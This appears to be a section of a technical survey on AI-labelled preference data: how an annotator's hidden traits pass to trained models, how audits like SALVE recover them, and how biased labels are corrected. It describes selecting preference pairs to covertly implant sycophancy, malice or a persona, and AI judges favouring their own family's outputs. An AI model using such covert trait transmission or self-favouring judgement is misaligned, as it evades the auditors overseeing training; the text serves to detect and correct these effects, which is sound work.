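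### What labels can carry without a trace in the text

An annotator that wrote none of the responses can still reward the ones most like its own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour their own family's responses and that these responses are also more predictable to them. Suppose the reward for a response rises with the logarithm of the probability $p_A$ that the annotator would have written it, with weight $w$. The formula for the optimal policy then becomes

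$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p_A(y\mid x)^{\,w/\beta}$$

The policy becomes a blend of the starting model and the annotator. With $w=0.05$, if the annotator assigns one response 100 times the probability of the other, it picks that response only 56% of the time, a preference that an audit could easily miss. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of that response over the other by ten. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't determine whether a policy trained on cooking questions will also move towards the annotator on political ones.

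Several experiments have tested whether a trained model can pick up an annotator's trait from preferences about unrelated subjects. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write continuations of number sequences. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between them. None of the prompts or responses mentioned animals. The researchers trained a model on these preferences with DPO and compared it with one trained on the reversed labels. The model trained on the original labels gave the animal a higher probability on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas.

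This is less of a concern for ordinary pipelines because the labels in that experiment came from the probabilities the judge assigned to each sequence. Most AI annotation instead asks the judge which of two responses it prefers. When the researchers did this, the model trained on the judge's labels usually showed a weaker preference for the animal than the model trained on reversed labels. A judge with the preference trained into it gave mixed results. A second round of DPO also weakened the effect for all three animals, although a second round of ordinary fine-tuning strengthened it.

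*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. The policy wrote invented syllables or numbers. A judge that had a favourite animal assigned each text a probability, which served as the reward. Each comparison used two runs that differed only in the judge's animal. Of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of text, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's favourite. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by 2% to 18%. The models' actual answers changed in only two of the twelve combinations tested, and with that many tests, both changes could be due to chance.

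The reward's dependence on the judge's animal caused the shift. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared, although the policy changed as much as before. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations had moved reliably, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. Some of the changes also appeared in the models' answers.

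All of these reliable effects occurred when the judge and the policy came from the same starting model. None of the 46 combinations with a judge from another family showed a reliable effect, and neither did any of the 16 that used larger judges. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer's model labels data for a copy of itself. An annotator such as gpt-oss-120b, labelling for the unrelated LLM-jp-4, seems less likely to pass on its traits. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also used a shared starting model and found that numerical labels for an unrelated task could pass on part of a visual preference. The student's wording also moved towards the teacher's, even after the researchers removed the animals' names.

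Using a different starting model doesn't fully prevent a trait from transferring, because the choice of which pairs to keep can also carry it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that carefully chosen subsets of an ordinary preference dataset can give a model a new persona, or make it reply in a language that the subset doesn't contain. These effects appeared across models with different architectures. The subsets were chosen deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary filtering has the same effects. But annotators influence selection in pipelines such as LLM-jp-4's, which is another reason to keep the discarded pairs.

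### What an audit of the text would miss

An audit can't rule out a trait of this kind just by reading the responses or asking a language model to explain the labels. The preferred number sequences show no more visible sign of a liking for lions than the rejected ones, so any explanation ICAI found would be about the numbers and not the liking for lions.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) offers a possible way to find such traits. Its method, SALVE, searches for an instruction that makes the training data as predictable as possible to a given model. It first learns the instruction as a set of numbers and has the model put those numbers into words. It then builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best fit the data. Unlike ICAI, SALVE uses the training objective to guide the search and doesn't need a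 model to notice the trait by reading.

SALVE recovered instructions from number sequences written by models that had been told to love an animal, and 18 of the 20 instructions named the right animal. In another method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions, with feedback on how well each one fit, but it never named the right animal in 20 attempts. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that hardly changed the model trained on it, so finding a trait in the data doesn't show that the trained model has acquired it.

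The test on preference data is closer to an audit. Hu and colleagues used the selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* to pick 25,000 real preference pairs that would make a model sycophantic, and another 25,000 that would make it malicious. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three runs produced an instruction from which a language model could often guess the trait. On random pairs, the instructions were nearly always generic. The instructions need careful reading, because one contains both a promise only to compliment people and the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". The recovery method has been tried only on data built to contain a hidden trait, and a single instruction may capture only the largest effect in a dataset. An auditor could run the method on the annotator's labels and on human labels for the same pairs, then investigate any trait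 that appears only with the annotator's labels.

### Comparing policies trained on different annotators' labels

As with length and style, the most direct test is to train copies of one model on different annotators' labels. Such experiments appear to be rare, but Li and colleagues ran a small one. They trained a Mistral model on human-written data, collected two responses to each prompt, and had GPT-4o and Gemini label the pairs. DPO on the two sets of labels gave a preference leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on text that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote.

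That suggests labels pass on much less than text does, but the 5.2% is hard to interpret. Rewording the evaluation prompt moved the scores of the text-trained models by as much as 10 points. Successful training should also produce a positive score even if the policy hasn't become more like GPT-4o, since a policy trained to satisfy GPT-4o should satisfy it more than a policy trained to satisfy Gemini does. And the experiment didn't compare the policies' political views, moral judgements or refusals.

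A better experiment would start with responses from models unrelated to the annotators. Two annotators from different families would label the same pairs, in both orders and with the same instructions. The researchers would then use DPO to train copies of one policy on each set of labels, with the same settings and several random seeds. Pairing the runs by seed is important because, in Kim and Choi's experiments, the movement common to both runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait signal, so comparing each policy only with its starting point would have hidden most effects.

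The annotators and the policies would all answer the same political and moral questions, and decide whether to fulfil the same borderline requests. Let $s_{PJ}$ be the share of questions on which the policy trained on annotator $P$'s labels gives the same answer as annotator $J$. The pull towards the annotators is

$$\text{pull}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\big]$$

This measure is zero if one policy agrees more with both annotators, or if both policies agree more with one of them. It is positive only if, on balance, each policy agrees more with its own annotator. Multiple-choice answers would keep differences in length and style from affecting the result.

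Only questions on which the two annotators disagree can show whether each policy has moved toward its own annotator's values. If policy A agrees with annotator A on 55% of these questions and policy B agrees with annotator A on 45%, detecting the difference takes about 390 of them, assuming the two policies' answers are independent. If the annotators disagree on a fifth of all questions, they would need to answer nearly 2,000 to yield that many. The researchers should also train two policies on separate sets of labels from the same annotator to measure how much policies differ by chance.

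Two more experiments would separate the possible sources of the trained model's traits and values. In the first, each annotator would label pairs that include its own responses. If the trained model then resembled the annotator more closely, the increase would show the effect of the annotator having written some of the responses. In the second, reward models built on two different base models would learn from the same labels, and each would be used to train a policy. If the policies' answers varied more with the base model than with the annotator, replacing the annotator would barely change the trained model's values.

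## Correcting the labels and checking the correction

Besides replacing the annotator, a developer can correct biased labels by changing some of them, adding new pairs, bringing in people, or adjusting the training loss. The best choice depends on what the audit found. An audit sometimes identifies particular labels that are wrong, such as those that reward a response for helping with a crime. More often it shows only that the annotator favours a trait too often, not which of its choices were due to that trait.

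### New instructions or a new annotator

The obvious first remedy is to rewrite the annotator's instructions and relabel the data. At Lambert's price of under a cent per AI label, relabelling 100,000 pairs in both orders costs less than $2,000. However, the effects of a new prompt are hard to predict. Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by changing the prompt, but a prompt that asked for reasoning and rubric scores made two of Soumik's judges more favourable to padding. A new prompt therefore needs testing on a few hundred edited pairs that cover both the trait it mentions and traits it doesn't.

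Instructions probably work best when they settle a trade-off. For example, "if both responses contain the same information, prefer the shorter one" covers a specific conflict, whereas "ignore length" doesn't specify how much an extra fact is worth. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned first almost never broke an instruction that covered the conflict they faced.

Switching to a different annotator helps only with biases that the new one lacks. For example, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4 would have removed the preference for padding that Soumik measured but kept the preference for Markdown.

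### A panel from several families

A panel has a similar limit. Suppose three annotators from different families make the same mistake on 12% of pairs because they share a bias, and each makes independent mistakes on 8% of the rest. A single annotator gets 19% of the labels wrong. A majority vote lowers that to 13.6%, but adding more annotators of the same kind can't bring the error rate below 12%.

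Panels are better suited to biases that differ between model families, such as a judge's preference for its own family. If one judge in a panel of three gives its own family the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues measured, averaging the three verdicts cuts the lift to about 2.2 points. Leaving that judge out whenever its family wrote one of the responses removes the lift.

To label preferences for the Skywork V2 reward models, Liu and colleagues asked each AI annotator several times and merged its answers, which reduces random error. They then merged the results across annotators. Neither step corrects a bias that all the annotators share. The human-labelled examples in the prompt might correct it, because they show the annotators how people judged similar pairs.

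### Flipping or relabelling flagged pairs

If an audit can identify the pairs with bad labels, changing a few of those labels can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues showed this on human labels from Chatbot Arena. Using their method, WIMHF, they had found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe one.

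The researchers flipped the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small Llama reward model on the modified data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, the model scored 8.9% when trained on the original labels and 46.2% after 1,000 flips. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

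The safety questions measure almost exactly the preference that the flips reversed, so a large gain on them is expected. A reward model trained this way might also favour refusing harmless requests, which a developer would have to test separately.

Flipping helps only if most of the flagged labels are wrong. If 90% are wrong, flipping them all leaves 10% wrong, but if 55% are wrong, it leaves 45% wrong. The share of wrong labels probably falls as the feature gets weaker, so a developer should read samples from several points down the ranking before choosing where to stop flipping. Below that point, a better annotator or a person can relabel the pairs one by one. Deleting them is simpler, but it removes evidence for the bad preference without adding any for the right one.

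Flipping labels is a poor way to correct a bias toward length. If an annotator picks the longer response 12 percentage points more often than people do, at least 12 labels in every 100 are wrong, but the difference in length doesn't show which ones. Flipping the 12 with the largest difference would correct the overall rate but could reverse many correct labels, since a much longer response may also be much more complete.

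### Adding edited pairs to the training data

Edited pairs can also be used to train a reward model to stop rewarding a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither response showed a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the label stayed the same. They then fine-tuned their four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs.

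On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Skew is how often the models chose the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | Edited pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
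| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. On length, the models chose the padded version less often, which brought their overall rate closer to the human one. But they disagreed with people on nearly as many pairs as before, so they had not learned when people accept padding.

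Results for structure and sycophancy got slightly worse, though both changes could be due to chance. The models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so neither needed correction. The new pairs lowered the rates anyway because the feature always appeared in the losing response. A developer who wants the reward model to ignore a feature could add it to winners as often as to losers. Where people have a real preference, the developer can use their choices on edited pairs to set the proportion.

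One round of training can reduce skew on several features at once. With 500 edited pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon, and from 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Scores on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

### Sending selected pairs to people

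Human labels cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels, so a developer has to choose which pairs people label. Choosing the pairs on which AI annotators disagree does little to correct shared biases. The three annotators in the panel example would disagree on about 19% of pairs. Even if people labelled all of those correctly, the error rate would fall only from 13.6% to about 12%, because the remaining errors are on pairs where all three annotators make the same mistake. At a dollar a label, each corrected label would cost about $12.

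Starting from known disagreements with people avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues ran such a loop for eight rounds. In each round they trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on human-labelled ones, and searched a large pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. If the model gave the human choice a probability $p$ of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%.

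Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so each human judgment influenced several AI labels. The human labels had to be good for this to work. The annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and check code by having it run. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

This stage produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage then extended the method to millions more. The smallest resulting reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. More data and a newer base model contributed to this result, but Liu and colleagues also report ablations that suggest the human labels, the human-guided AI labels and the strict protocol helped.

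An auditor can adapt the loop by comparing the annotator's labels with people's on a random sample, finding the kinds of pairs they disagree on, and having people label more pairs of those kinds. The first sample has to be random, or the auditor may never find a shared bias.

### Correcting the training loss

A statistical correction can apply what people reveal on a subset to the whole dataset, without deciding which labels are wrong. Suppose AI labels favour the longer response in 70% of all pairs. On a random subset that people also labelled, the AI labels favour it in 72% and the human labels in 60%. The annotator's bias on the subset is 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is

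$$70\%-(72\%-60\%)=58\%$$

This rate is lower than the human rate of 60% because, judging by the AI labels, the subset seems to have contained slightly more pairs in which the longer response looked better.

The corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone only if the human and AI labels usually agree. With 500 shared pairs and a very large number of AI labels, the rate estimated from the human labels alone has a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points if the labels disagree on 20% of the shared pairs, and 2.4 points if they disagree on 30%. In this example, adding the AI labels makes the estimate less precise when disagreement is above about 25%.

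The subset also has to represent the dataset. Suppose the auditor flags 20% of the pairs as doubtful, and the gap between AI and human labels is 40 points in those pairs and 5 points in the others. The overall gap is 12 points (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5). If people label 400 pairs of each kind, the gap on the subset is 22.5 points, and the corrected rate is incorrectly put at 47.5%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the dataset gives the correct gap of 12 points. A developer who sends selected pairs to people should therefore record each pair's chance of selection.

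Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their debiased loss is the ordinary loss on the AI labels minus an estimate of its bias:

$$\hat L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

The first sum covers the $N$ AI-labelled pairs, and the second covers the $n$ pairs with both AI and human labels. Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, $\hat z$ is the AI label and $z$ is the human label. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the responses people saw and those in the AI-labelled data.

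The bracket is zero where the two labels agree, so only disagreements affect the correction. With 100,000 AI-labelled pairs, 500 shared pairs and equal weights, each disagreement counts as much as 200 AI-labelled pairs. If the developer mixed the human labels in with the rest instead, those 500 labels would make up only 0.5% of the data and change almost nothing.

For a disagreement, the bracket simplifies to $-h$, where $h$ is the policy's implicit reward for the AI's choice minus that for the human's choice. Minimising the corrected loss therefore pushes $h$ down with a constant gradient, even after the policy has come to favour the human's choice, whereas the ordinary DPO loss flattens out. A flexible model could overfit a few hundred disagreements this way, so a developer should monitor its performance on held-out human labels and stop training if it worsens.

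The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The human labels represent the preferences that the developer wants, and people judged the pairs independently.
- The same annotator, with the same configuration, labelled the shared pairs and the rest.
- Both sets of prompts come from the same source, and people saw every kind of response that appears in the AI-labelled data. No weight can make up for a kind they never saw.
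- The Bradley-Terry formula describes the human choices, the rewards are bounded, and the policy can represent the best solution.

The annotator doesn't have to be unbiased, but one that disagrees with people less often saves money on human labels. The part of the error bound due to human labels depends on the disagreement rate divided by $n$, so halving that rate roughly halves the number of human labels needed.

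Xia and colleagues tested the method by planting a different bias in the AI labels for each of three tasks. By default, 20% of the pairs had reliable labels. The table shows how often the trained policy's responses beat a fixed set of comparison responses.

| Task | Planted bias | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on reliable labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
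| Summaries | Length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Self-preference | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The last column shows the ideal case, in which every pair has a reliable label. The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to it. On summaries, debiased DPO with 10% reliable labels scored 73.4%, slightly above the 72.5% for ordinary DPO with 30% reliable labels. A second judge not used in training rated the two about equal.

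These gains are encouraging but modest. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "reliable" labels for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model supplied them for the reviews. Human labels would be noisier. Each result also comes from a single trained policy, so the published margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

The main comparisons also lack a policy trained only on the 20% of reliable labels. This matters because the biased annotators disagreed with the reliable labels on 33% to 37% of pairs, and at that rate the simple correction above would be less precise than the human labels alone. The results show that the correction beats mixing the labels, but not that the AI labels were worth keeping.

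### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can fix the problem it targets and still make the trained model worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. The runs of their small Llama model described earlier had no length penalty. In other runs, they subtracted a penalty for each token, at two strengths, with four training runs at each setting.

With the stronger penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The runs without a penalty stayed at the original model's level on all three measures, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, which may explain the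 higher confidence. Some of the accuracy loss could also come directly from the shorter responses, if the model had been using the extra words to work out the answer.

The formula for the optimal policy shows when to expect this. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of traits, and the traits are normally distributed in the starting model's responses. If a correction removes a reward of $a$ points per standard deviation of length, the average of another trait $j$ changes by

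$$\Delta_j=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\rho_j$$

standard deviations, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and that trait in the starting model's responses. With $a$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, a trait with a correlation of −0.3 rises by 0.3 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of +0.3 falls by as much. If the starting model's longer responses are more accurate and less confident, removing the reward for length lowers accuracy and raises confidence. If its longer responses are less accurate, the same correction improves accuracy.

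The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the labels and the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that it can't be determined from scores on a fixed set of audited responses. They construct four starting models for which the audit data, the reward model and the correction are identical. Quality improves for two of the models and falls for the other two, and in each pair another bias shifts for only one model. An auditor who knew the true quality of every audited response still couldn't tell which of the four cases applied.

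A partial exception is when the audited responses come from the starting model itself, because the auditor can then reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate is unreliable if training favours responses that the starting model rarely produces.

A correction for length bias can do well on an audit and still have bad effects. One published method subtracts the part of the reward that a smooth curve can predict from length. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and found that the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools all the prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring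 longer responses. When one of the corrected models picked the best of several answers to those problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on mitigating such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved, but they didn't track enough other traits to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality, and none of the 30 measured its confidence.

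### Checks to repeat after a correction

The first checks concern the labels, or the reward model if the correction changed only that:

1. Test the corrected trait on new edited pairs, in both orders, and compare the result with the human rate. The pairs used to design the correction can't serve as the test.
2. Test the other traits too, and repeat the regression on all of them for each type of request. Any correlation with reward should compare responses to the same prompt.
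3. Compare the corrected labels with held-out human labels and known answers. A correction for length that also makes the annotator miss complete answers has gone too far.
4. Make the same number of changes to randomly chosen pairs as a control. If the random version has a similar effect, the audit didn't identify the right pairs.

Passing these checks doesn't show what training will do, so the developer also has to look at a policy's outputs. A first test that takes little compute is to sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model, pick the best one with the old reward model and again with the new one, and compare the picks. If the results look good, the developer can train short runs on the old and new labels, with the same settings and several random seeds.

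5. Measure traits that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and the earlier results suggest adding formatting and refusals. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so rewarding brevity could also reward flattery. (Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.) Testing many extra traits produces some false alarms, so a surprising change needs a second set of runs.
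6. Measure accuracy on open-ended questions. In the same experiment, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, and a developer who had relied on it would have missed the 15-point drop on TriviaQA.
7. Check the scale of the rewards. A correction that happens to shrink all of them weakens every habit that the policy learns, including the good ones. Comparing the old and new policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model separates a real correction from weaker training.
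8. Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different family, because the side effects depend on how traits go together in the starting model's responses.

A developer who trains in rounds has to repeat these checks each round. Training changes which traits appear in the policy's responses and how they combine, so a correction that worked on the first set of pairs may fail on the next.
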